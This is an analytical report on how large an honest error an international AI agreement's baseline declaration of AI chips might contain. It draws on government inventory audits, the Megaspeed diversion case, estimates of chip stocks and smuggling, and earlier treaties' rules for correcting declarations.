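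The dates roughly separate the effect of the new definition from other causes. The first increase, of 1,039, came with the new definition. The other 7,451 centres appeared on the lists later, while the definition stayed much the same. Some of these were small server rooms and closets that agencies had already listed in 2010 but OMB had left out of its total. Agencies had also become better at identifying their data centres, as an OMB spokeswoman said in FCW's *OMB underestimates data center numbers* (2013), and some of the centres may have been new.

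The best estimate of sites that agencies had overlooked comes from the period after May 2014. Agencies had by then used the wider definition for more than two years, but they added another 926 centres in the next eighteen months. If all of these existed in 2014, that year's list was missing about 9 per cent of the sites. The true share is probably lower, since agencies may have built some of the centres later or known about a room without realising they had to report it. SiliconANGLE's *Federal data center consolidation plan goes awry with 2,000 ‘forgotten’ facilities* (2015) reported 2,000 centres that GAO had not heard of, but GAO's own totals rose by less than half that number.

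The December 2011 estimate was much less accurate, including only 30 per cent of the data centres that agencies eventually listed under the same basic definition. This is the more worrying precedent for a chip baseline because it shows what can happen when hundreds of offices have to apply an unfamiliar definition. There had also been an early sign of false confidence when OMB reported in October 2010 that every agency had submitted an inventory and a plan. According to GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2014), nearly all of them still had an incomplete inventory or plan in 2011 and 2012.

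### Large sites and small ones

Almost all the uncertainty was about minor sites. Agencies divide their data centres into "core" centres, which are the main hubs for their computing, and "non-core" centres. Between May 2014 and November 2015 the number of core centres fell from 242 to 224, while the number of non-core centres rose from 9,416 to 10,360.

Missing many small sites distorts a count of equipment less than it distorts a count of sites. Suppose a state has 900,000 chips in 100 large data centres and another 100,000 in 2,000 small server rooms. If its first declaration covers every large centre but only 30 per cent of the small rooms, it misses two-thirds of the sites but only 7 per cent of the chips.

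GAO staff looked for missing entries and outliers, compared the reported closures with a public website, and questioned officials about discrepancies, but they did not visit any data centres to check the totals. The figures therefore show how the agencies' lists changed, but the true number of sites remains unknown. The 2015 list also included 3,125 data centres that agencies had already closed.

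The recount also changed how many data centres the agencies had to close. OMB wanted them to close 40 per cent by the end of 2015, and later applied this goal to non-core centres only. The agencies closed more than twice the 1,253 centres required under the 2011 estimate, but fell 1,023 short of the 4,144 required under the 2015 list. An agreement that limited each state's chips to a percentage of its baseline would have the same problem, because every honest correction to the baseline would change the limit.

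A later total, reported in Data Center Dynamics' *GAO*, was 12,062. The article concluded that nobody could tell how many data centres the government had added over the decade. In June 2019 OMB narrowed the definition of a data centre, so agencies could remove centres from their lists without switching off any servers. They dropped about 4,500, according to HSToday.

### A million lost aircraft parts

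The United States and its allies fly the F-35 fighter and share a pool of spare parts for it. The Pentagon owns the parts, and two contractors manage them at more than 50 sites around the world. GAO's *F-35 Program* (2023) reports that one contractor lost over 1 million parts, worth more than $85 million, between May 2018 and October 2022. Military Times' *Auditors* (2023) identifies that contractor as Lockheed Martin, which is responsible for the aircraft itself.

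The lost parts cost about $85 each on average, so most of them were probably small items such as bolts and screws, which are a poor comparison for AI chips. But in the last three months of 2019 the contractor also lost 34 actuator doors worth about $95,000 each and 14 batteries worth about $150,000 each. Those 48 items made up 6 per cent of the value of all the losses.

Contractors may discover a loss through a periodic count, a subcontractor's report or an incomplete shipment. The Pentagon's F-35 office is then supposed to review each loss and decide who is liable. By October 2022 it had done this for less than 2 per cent of the million parts, and the contractor had not yet reported about 940,000 of them. GAO noted that the Pentagon did not know whether the losses were accidental or deliberate.

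The F-35 office puts its error rate at about 1 per cent, compared with a government goal of 5 per cent, according to Dayton Daily News' *GAO*. This figure is hard to interpret. If it means that 1 per cent of the parts are lost, the pool must contain about 100 million parts. But the office could not give the total quantity, cost or locations of the parts, even after spending about $12 million on an inventory, according to AviationPros' *Pentagon Cannot Account for Thousands of F-35 Parts, GAO Says*.

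The 1 per cent might come from sample counts, which do not require a total for the whole pool. But if staff choose the sample from the contractor's list, they will not find parts that are missing from it. The dollar figures are also inconclusive. Officials estimate that the pool is worth billions of dollars, and $85 million would be about 4 per cent of $2 billion but less than 1 per cent of $10 billion.

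### Why the Pentagon could not count its parts

Much of the trouble came from a disagreement over who had to keep track of the parts. Pratt & Whitney, the engine maker, accepts that the parts are government property in its care and reports every loss through the Pentagon's official system. Lockheed Martin does not accept this, and it records losses in its own spreadsheets and reports them to the F-35 office from time to time. The Pentagon's offices could not agree on which contractor was right. The owners, hosts and tenants of AI chips could easily have the same dispute.

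Ownership can also change while a part stays in the same place. A part installed on an Australian F-35 belongs to the Australian air force, but it belongs to the Pentagon once a mechanic removes it. A correct count of the American pool therefore depends on which parts are installed that day.

In October 2022 more than 19,000 surplus, obsolete or unusable parts, including over 500 bald tyres, were waiting for the F-35 office to decide what to do with them. Some had waited as long as five years. Broken chips could pile up in the same way while awaiting certified destruction.

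In 2025 the Pentagon failed its annual audit for the eighth year in a row. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails another audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025), it still could not verify that the listed parts in the pool existed, that the list was complete, or what the parts were worth.

In June 2026 GAO reported that the count was still unfinished. Until the end of the 2025 financial year, the F-35 office counted only equipment worth more than $1 million. In 2026 its staff were visiting individual sites, but they relied on data the contractors gave them there. The office had not designed its earlier counts to test whether the contractors' lists were complete. As a result, no full inventory yet shows how many of the million lost parts have been found.

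### The gap in Megaspeed's chips

US authorities are investigating allegations that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China in breach of American export controls. Megaspeed says that it takes the controls seriously and that it has cooperated with US inspections.

The case became public largely through reporting by Bloomberg, which compared several records of Megaspeed's chips. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Bloomberg later found that Nvidia had given US officials a count 50,000 chips too low, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). If Bloomberg measured that shortfall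 against the 136,000 imports, Nvidia's count was about 86,000.

| Record | What it covers | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | Imports from 2023 to November 2025 | At least 136,000 |
| Nvidia's count for US officials | Sales to Megaspeed through Nvidia's partners | About 86,000 |
| Nvidia's visits to data centres | Blackwell chips that staff saw | A few thousand |
| Nvidia's visits to warehouses | Chips in storage | Not disclosed |

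The gap of 50,000 is therefore a difference between two sets of records, not the result of inspectors looking for 136,000 chips and finding 86,000. The visits to data centres were closer to a physical inventory, and they left a larger gap, because Blackwell chips made up more than half of the imported hardware and Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand.

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. The next month, it said that it had inspected more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, and that none of it had gone to China. It would not say whether the number of chips in storage matched the number missing.

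Installation can take months, but most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, a long time to leave such expensive equipment unused. Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

Gaps in Nvidia's records could explain the 50,000 without any chips being missing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* points out that Nvidia sells most of its data centre GPUs through other companies, so it may not know about every sale. Confusing dies with packages could have the same effect, since counting both dies in each of 50,000 Blackwell packages would make the import total 50,000 too high. There is no evidence that this happened, but comparing serial numbers would rule it out.

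Other records of Megaspeed's hardware also conflict. Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the US government has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Yet Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million. International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026) relays a report that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, almost three times the value of its known imports. Both figures could be right, because a company may sign contracts for chips it never receives.

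### The investigations and the census

The US Department of Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a government statement summarised in TechPowerUp's *U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice Issue Rare Joint-Statement*. Commerce agents later searched Megaspeed's premises with the Singaporean police to check how the company was using its chips. The Department of Justice has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

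Malaysia is also investigating whether SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, re-exported any chips. On 13 November 2026 its trade ministry said that it was working with customs officials on the investigation and had never cleared either company (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

Later that month the Department of Commerce put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, attributes the listing to concern about the diversion of advanced chips to China. The listing does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

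On 12 November, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its compliance with export controls. Because Megaspeed chose the firm, it matters that investigators can check the count. If the firm records every chip's serial number, investigators will be able to compare the results with sales records and recheck a sample themselves.

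The census can show which chips Megaspeed has in late 2026, but not where they were when Nvidia's staff visited a year earlier. If some are missing, investigators will need sales, repair and disposal records to find out whether the company sold them legally, threw them away or sent them to China.

Megaspeed's gap of 50,000 chips out of 136,000, or 37 per cent, does not show what share of their chips honest companies lose track of. The company's true inventory difference could be zero if all the chips are in warehouses, and the gap is not an honest error if the company smuggled them. The case also attracted attention because the gap was large and suspicious, so it would not be typical even if there were an innocent explanation. For similar reasons, the gap cannot simply be added to a smuggling total, and Epoch AI adjusts its own estimate for allegations that may be false or overstated.

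### What range do the audits support?

| Count | Method | Share missing or unrecorded | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 spare parts | Contractors' records and periodic counts | About 1% of parts, by the F-35 office's own figure | Unknown |
| Federal data centres, May 2014 | Agencies' own lists | Up to 9% of sites | 926 added by November 2015 |
| Federal data centres, December 2011 | OMB's estimate | Up to 70% of sites | 7,451 added by November 2015 |

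A reasonable error range for a well-run holder is 1 to 5 per cent of items, though neither figure is an audited result. The F-35 office reported the 1 per cent for itself, and auditors do not consider that office well run. The 5 per cent is the government's goal, so it reflects how much error officials will accept. Three missing chips in a sample of 1,000 would be ordinary carelessness by either standard.

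The data centre lists support a range of roughly 10 to 70 per cent for the share of sites that a badly run holder misses. The share of equipment missed could be much smaller if the large sites are all on the list. The F-35 audits give no upper limit for equipment, because nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how many parts there should be.

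## How large an error should an honest chip baseline contain?

An honest first declaration of AI chips might leave out about 1 per cent of a state's computing capacity through ordinary carelessness, if large data centres hold most of its chips. That figure depends on assumed error rates, and plausible changes to the assumptions could put it anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 per cent. Smuggled chips could add much more. Outsiders could not confirm the figure, because their estimates of chip stocks can be wrong by tens of per cent.

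### How outsiders estimate the stock

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate their number from financial data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* splits Nvidia's revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each amount by an estimated average price.

The result is sensitive to that price. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, Hopper revenue came to about $126 billion. That would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

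The model's final estimate was 4.3 million Hoppers, about 7 per cent more than Nvidia's figure. Its total for the newer Blackwell chips was about 15 per cent too low, so the two errors nearly cancel in a count of chips. But a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, so the model's estimate of combined computing capacity was about 7 per cent too low. The test was also easier than an independent one, because the researchers had raised the Hopper prices in their model partly to fit what Nvidia had disclosed.

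Estimates for other makers have been less accurate. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed how many it had, according to Epoch's *Changelog*. Two months earlier, new assumptions about which generations of Google's TPU were in production had raised the estimated capacity of all TPUs by 36 per cent, but the estimated number of chips by only 5 per cent.

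Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. With the same uncertainty, a national stock estimated at 5 million H100-equivalents would have a 90 per cent range of about 3.3 to 7.5 million.

### Who owns the chips, and where are they?

Assigning chips to owners requires further estimates. Nvidia says about half its data centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, but does not give each one's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses financial analysts' estimates instead, and checks some of them against what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

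The rest is harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used the same data to show how much of the world stock has a known owner. They call the units chips, but the figures appear to be H100-equivalents:

| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies identified by name | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.1 | 6% |
| Smaller known companies and unknown owners | 3.4 | 17% |
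| **Total** | **20.2** | **100%** |

By one estimate, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. A government with access to company records would identify more of the owners, but it would also have to trace many small buyers.

Knowing who owns AI chips is not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers look for data centres in news reports, building permits and satellite images. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then the number of chips from the power. They expect four-fifths of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Their first estimate for one Microsoft site was an impossible 1.5 gigawatts, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

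On 3 December 2026, the sites Epoch AI had mapped held an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. If they all have as much computing capacity per megawatt as the five largest, they hold about 17 million H100-equivalents. The world total would then be about 37 million, but the uncertainty in coverage alone would put it between 22 and 57 million.

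### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world stock. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Its researchers approached the total from both ends of the trade. They added up alleged cases of diversion, in which chips left their legal route, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Separately, they estimated sales on China's grey market from press reports about dealers. For each method they ran simulations that drew every uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range:

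| Method | Main uncertainty | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Share of smuggling that has come to light | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | Number of dealers and sales per dealer | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Both combined | | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that: an American indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and Megaspeed, for which the researchers counted about 50,000 chips as allegedly diverted. The researchers assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had come to light, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling.

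The resale estimate is based on an assumed 38 to 150 dealers active in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying two such uncertain numbers gives a very wide range.

The combined range is narrower than either of the others because the researchers averaged the two sets of simulations. Averaging reduces uncertainty only if the two methods tend to be wrong in different ways. The methods share some cases and both rely heavily on investigative journalism, so the combined range is probably too narrow.

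The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median for 2024 alone is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these claims unreliable. Epoch AI's median for 2024 is 169,000 chips, but the agreement provides only modest support because Epoch's resale model borrows from CNAS's.

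### Can a government leave out smuggled chips in good faith?

Officials can leave smuggled chips out of a declaration in good faith only if they do not know about them. If they know about the chips, or bought them for a secret project, the omission is concealment, even though the declared total is the same.

Chinese customers had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. If smugglers had brought in another 660,000 and none of them were recorded in the register, China's declaration would be 37 per cent too low. Across the 90 per cent range for smuggling, the shortfall would be between 21 and 59 per cent.

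Chinese officials would probably find some of these chips. According to Epoch AI, selling them is not illegal inside China, so their owners have less reason to hide them from the Chinese government than from American prosecutors. The owners might still not report them if American inspectors were going to read the register.

Smuggling also creates errors in the countries the chips pass through. Suppose a manufacturer's records show 50,000 chips sold to a company in Malaysia, which secretly sends them to China. An honest Malaysian count would be 50,000 below the sales records. An honest Chinese count might miss the same chips, but China's accounts would show no gap.

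### An error budget for an invented state

An error budget divides a total into parts, assigns each part an error rate, and adds up the resulting errors. The example here is an invented state that has legally acquired 5 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about that many at the end of 2025, based on the 25 per cent share of all computing capacity sold since 2022 given in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The five largest known AI data centres together held slightly fewer in late 2026.

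In this budget a large site has more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, a medium site has between 1,000 and 10,000, and a small holder has fewer than 1,000. All the percentages are assumptions:

| Holder | Share of stock | H100-equivalents | Share missed | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 90% | 4,500,000 | 0.3% | 13,500 |
| Medium sites | 8% | 400,000 | 3% | 12,000 |
| Small holders | 2% | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 |
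| **Total** | **100%** | **5,000,000** | **1.1%** | **55,500** |

Small holders have 2 per cent of the capacity but account for 54 per cent of the omissions. The 30,000 H100-equivalents they leave out could be well over 30,000 chips, since they may own older models. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents, so if all the omitted chips were A100s, there would be about 95,000 of them.

### How realistic is the split between large and small?

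There are no good data on small sites, but researchers agree that large sites hold most AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of a large dataset of these machines, expects the vast majority of AI chips to be in clusters large enough to meet its definition of an AI supercomputer, with some sold to individuals and small research groups. The 99 sites that Epoch AI has mapped are too few to confirm a figure of 90 per cent, because more than half the world's capacity is probably elsewhere. Epoch AI warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

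Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips and many small ones hold the rest. An exponent sets how quickly clusters become rarer as size increases. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the size threshold a hundredfold leaves a tenth as many clusters above it. If clusters range from 16 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, this exponent puts 92 per cent of capacity in large sites, 6 per cent in medium ones and 2 per cent with small holders, which is close to the split in the budget.

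Older figures for data centres of every kind suggest a less concentrated pattern. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimates that the world had about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, another 400 between 10 and 100 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures imply an exponent of about 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.8, large sites would have only 70 per cent of the capacity, and medium sites and small holders would have about 15 per cent each.

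The budget uses the more concentrated split because companies have built huge sites for AI since then. Ordinary data centres also include thousands of company server rooms that may have no AI chips. But if the flatter pattern applied to AI chips, the same error rates would produce 258,000 omissions, or 5.2 per cent.

### Where do the error rates come from?

The 3 per cent for medium sites is the midpoint of the 1 to 5 per cent range that audits suggest for well-run holders of government equipment.

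The 0.3 per cent for large sites is more optimistic than those audits. The argument for it is that owners have good reason to keep track of AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and lose them money when idle. At this rate, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips would overlook 300, or about four full Nvidia racks. No published audit of a large AI data centre confirms that operators achieve an error rate this low.

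Chips that an owner has bought but not yet installed are the most likely reason for a worse result. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were in operation. If it declared only those, its total would be 8 per cent too low. The same mistake at every large site in the invented state would leave out about 375,000 H100-equivalents, almost seven times the whole budget. The low rate therefore assumes clear instructions to count chips in warehouses as well as in machine rooms.

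The 30 per cent for small holders is little more than a guess. In the American count of federal data centres, agencies' lists missed up to 9 per cent of sites after years of practice, and an early official estimate missed up to 70 per cent. Scher and colleagues' proposed timetable also suggests a high rate. They expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those between 16 and 100 within two years. Under their draft treaty, a state's register is due within 120 days, long before Scher and colleagues expect the state to have found the smallest clusters.

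Changing the assumptions gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Omitted | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55,500 | 1.1% |
| All three groups do better (0.1%, 1% and 10%) | 18,500 | 0.4% |
| Medium sites miss 5% | 63,500 | 1.3% |
| Large sites miss 1% | 87,000 | 1.7% |
| Small holders miss 70% | 95,500 | 1.9% |
| Stock split 70%, 15% and 15% | 258,000 | 5.2% |
| Large sites miss 5% | 267,000 | 5.3% |

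The total is very sensitive to how much of the stock small holders have. A small change at the large sites also affects it a good deal, because they hold so much, while the medium sites hardly matter. Negotiators would learn more from a careful survey of small holders and a trial audit of one large site than from better satellite pictures.

The budget covers only omissions. Double counting offsets them, so it can make a declaration look more accurate than it is. If the large sites in the first version also counted 0.5 per cent of their chips twice, they would add 22,500 chips that don't exist. The declared total would then be only 33,000 too low, even though the register contained 78,000 errors.

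### Adding the smuggled chips

Smuggled chips need their own line because they do not depend on how carefully anyone counts. The next table adds them to the 5 million legal ones, keeps the 55,500 ordinary omissions, and assumes that the government finds none of them:

| Smuggled H100-equivalents in the country | Total omitted | Share of true stock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55,500 | 1.1% |
| 150,000 (3% of the legal stock) | 205,500 | 4.0% |
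| 290,000 | 345,500 | 6.5% |
| 660,000 | 715,500 | 12.6% |
| 1,600,000 | 1,655,500 | 25.1% |

The last three rows use the low, middle and high estimates for China, with a legal stock more than four times as large as China's was at the end of 2025. Most states would be near the top of the table, because smugglers have little reason to take chips to a country that can buy them legally. Applying the world average of 3 per cent to every state would therefore be wrong for almost all of them.

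### Would plutonium's 2.5 per cent do instead?

Applying the 2.5 per cent gap from the American plutonium account would be simpler than using the budget. It would allow the invented state an error of 125,000 H100-equivalents, a little over twice the 55,500 above. The two figures are similar in size mostly by coincidence.

The 2.5 per cent figure is an inventory difference, while the 1.1 per cent figure is an error in the declared stock, and either can exist without the other. A state making its first declaration may not have a book inventory to compare with its count, unless someone builds one from sales records.

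The error in honest accounts also varies over time and from one account to another. Later recoveries and corrections would lower the plutonium figure to about 1.4 per cent. A baseline based on the American uranium account would instead allow for about 20,000 missing H100-equivalents, and one based on the British plutonium account would predict a surplus of 85,000.

A single percentage also ignores who holds a country's chips and how many were smuggled, which are the features that matter most. Suppose two states each have 5 million legal H100-equivalents and the error rates in the original budget. In the first, large sites hold 99 per cent of the stock, small holders have 0.2 per cent, and nothing has been smuggled. Its expected omission is about 19,000, or 0.4 per cent. The second has the original split and 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, so it could honestly omit 12.6 per cent. An allowance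 of 2.5 per cent would be about six times too generous for the first state and five times too strict for the second.

The plutonium record does support the looser conclusion that careful institutions can be wrong by a few per cent for decades. That is a reason to distrust a chip declaration presented as perfect, but it can't be used to estimate how large an error an honest chip baseline should contain.

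### What could 55,500 H100-equivalents do?

An omission matters more if someone can use the missing chips together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train an AI model. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that. The next table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limit. It uses their assumption of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second for each H100-equivalent, though real training is usually slower.

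| Size of each cluster | Clusters that add up to 55,500 | Time for one cluster to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 55,500 | 1 | 5 hours |
| 5,000 | 11 | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | About 56 | 12 days |
| 100 | 555 | 117 days |
| 16 | About 3,500 | 2 years |
| 1 | 55,500 | 32 years |

If the chips were all in one place, their operator could pass the limit in an afternoon and reach about 140 times the limit in a month, but if they were scattered in groups of 16, each group would need two years to reach it. In the error budget, small holders have more than half of the omitted capacity. Most of the chips missed at large sites would be spares, mislaid servers or warehouse stock, and few of them would be connected to one another.

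Medium sites are the exception. They contribute only 12,000 H100-equivalents to the budget, but if these were a dozen forgotten clusters of 1,000 each, any one of them could break the limit in less than two weeks. An inspector with little time should therefore worry more about one missing medium site than about the same number of chips spread across hundreds of offices.

Developers may also be able to train a model across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips could be dangerous in combination, so it recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Chips left out by honest mistake are less likely to be combined, because their owners have no common plan and may not know of one another. But someone could buy or rent those chips later. Unregistered chips would be especially useful to a developer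 who wanted to avoid inspection, so an innocent mistake in the baseline could make later cheating easier.

A single missing cluster is more dangerous but also easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect AI sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 55,500 H100-equivalents would use more than 50 megawatts. Even a large site could be missed, though. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

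According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which works out at roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the invented state left a site of that size out of its baseline, perhaps because the site was secret, its error would rise from 1.1 to about 3.2 per cent. The uncounted chips would also be in one place, ready to use.

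Old omissions become a smaller share of the stock as it grows. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that tracking newly made chips is much easier than tracking those already sold, because so few factories make them. If a state recorded all its new chips and its stock tripled in a year, as Epoch AI estimates the world's did in 2025, the 55,500 omitted chips would fall from 1.1 to 0.4 per cent of the stock. They would also gradually wear out or become obsolete. Until then they would keep their computing power, and they could become more of a threat if developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer calculations.

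## How should an agreement treat errors that are not cheating?

An agreement could treat an honest omission as a mistake to correct and penalize only governments that hide chips, refuse to explain a gap or use unregistered chips for forbidden work. But inspectors who find an unlisted cluster often won't know at first why it was missing, so the rules have to work before anyone knows the motive.

### A strict rule or a published tolerance?

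The invented state in the error budget unintentionally leaves out about 55,500 of its 5 million H100-equivalents. If a treaty required a complete list and counted any omission as a violation, that state would break the treaty on the day it filed its declaration. Its officials would also have a reason to keep quiet about any cluster they found later, because reporting it would mean admitting a violation.

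A tolerance for omissions lets the governments that count most accurately hide the most chips. If the treaty forgives omissions of up to 2 per cent, or 100,000 H100-equivalents, a government that misses only 0.4 per cent through honest error could hide another 80,000 and stay within the limit. One that misses 1.9 per cent could hide only 5,000.

Keeping the limit secret would not help much. Honest officials would not know how accurately they had to count, and a government could work out the limit by watching which gaps led to inspections.

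The tolerance does less harm if it only limits accusations of cheating. The treaty can still require a state to register every covered chip as soon as anyone finds it, however small the total omission. This is possible because an unregistered chip is an object that someone can find, whereas a plutonium measurement error cannot be traced to particular grams. A cheat could still use the tolerance to judge how many chips to risk hiding, but would have to register any that inspectors found.

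### How earlier treaties handled first figures

Under nuclear safeguards, a state must submit its initial report quickly, but the IAEA can take years to judge whether the report is correct and complete. South Africa's uranium accounts had an unexplained discrepancy throughout the years of checking, and the IAEA did not treat the discrepancy itself as a violation. In North Korea, by contrast, physical evidence contradicted the declaration.

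The IAEA can wait partly because it checks the declaration against other evidence. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the agency compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports and trade data.

A chip agreement would need rules for correctness as well as completeness. If a register incorrectly listed 1,000 chips that do not exist, a government could later bring 1,000 secret chips into use under those entries. The false entries would also raise the cap if the treaty limited each state's stock to a percentage of its baseline.

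American and Soviet missile treaties made revision routine. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. The treaty included a list of their missiles and sites as of 1 November 1987. Article IX required each side to supply new figures within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and every six months after that. The 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range weapons, also required updates every six months.

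Most of these updates recorded missiles that the two sides had moved or destroyed, so they are only a partial precedent for correcting mistakes. But they gave each government a regular occasion to change a figure without causing alarm. Inspectors also checked the data, making hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START, according to Scher and colleagues. Missiles were much easier to list than chips, because the armed forces owned them all and kept them at known bases.

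### 120 days or two years?

An agreement can easily require more than its drafters expect, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty gives each state 120 days to locate and inventory every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it into a declared facility, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and network connections, with serial numbers where available. The state must then update the register at least every 90 days.

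The threshold is low because Scher and colleagues want to make secret training impractically slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that the threshold might one day have to fall to eight.

An appendix to the draft gives a slower timetable for finding the clusters. The middle column shows how long a cluster of each size would need to reach the draft's limit on training:

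| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the training limit | Authorities should have registered it by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two columns match closely. Authorities would register clusters of each size at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden training run started when the treaty took effect. This order is sensible, but it does not fit the treaty's deadline. On day 120, the authorities would still have about 600 days left to find the clusters between 16 and 100.

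A register that left out clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents would omit about 60 per cent of all covered clusters but only 0.5 per cent of the capacity, if cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.5, which roughly matches the error budget. In the invented state, that is roughly 600 of 1,000 clusters, and 25,000 of 5 million H100-equivalents. With an exponent of 0.8, it would omit 77 per cent of the clusters and 5 per cent of the capacity.

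The timetable can be read more generously. It also calls for owners to report every covered cluster by day 100, so the next two years may be for tracking down owners who did not. That could work in practice, but the treaty makes the state responsible for all its clusters, so a government that followed the timetable would still miss the deadline if a few universities failed to report.

The deadline for moving the chips is also tight. According to the commentary on the draft, authorities could locate large data centres in days or weeks, but consolidation could take longer because it might require building more space.

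The inventory article calls for an "accurate" register and specifies no margin for honest error. The 90-day updates would give a state six chances to add missing clusters before the end of the second year, but the article does not specify whether a late entry counts as a violation. The draft commits states to a dispute process meant to avoid unnecessary "protective actions". The commentary mentions disabling the chips of a state that "persists" in violating the agreement, which suggests a state that promptly corrected an omission would have less to fear.

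The draft's rule on training is clearer. A state that discovers a training run above the limit must report it and stop it. A similar rule for clusters could require a state that discovers one to report it and keep it idle until inspectors arrive.

Scher and colleagues considered putting staged deadlines into the treaty, starting with clusters above 100,000 in the first ten days, but worried that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips. That objection is serious for large clusters, which could do a lot of damage in a few extra weeks, but weak for a cluster of 16, which would need two years to reach the limit. Staged deadlines that followed the table would therefore remove the contradiction while adding little risk.

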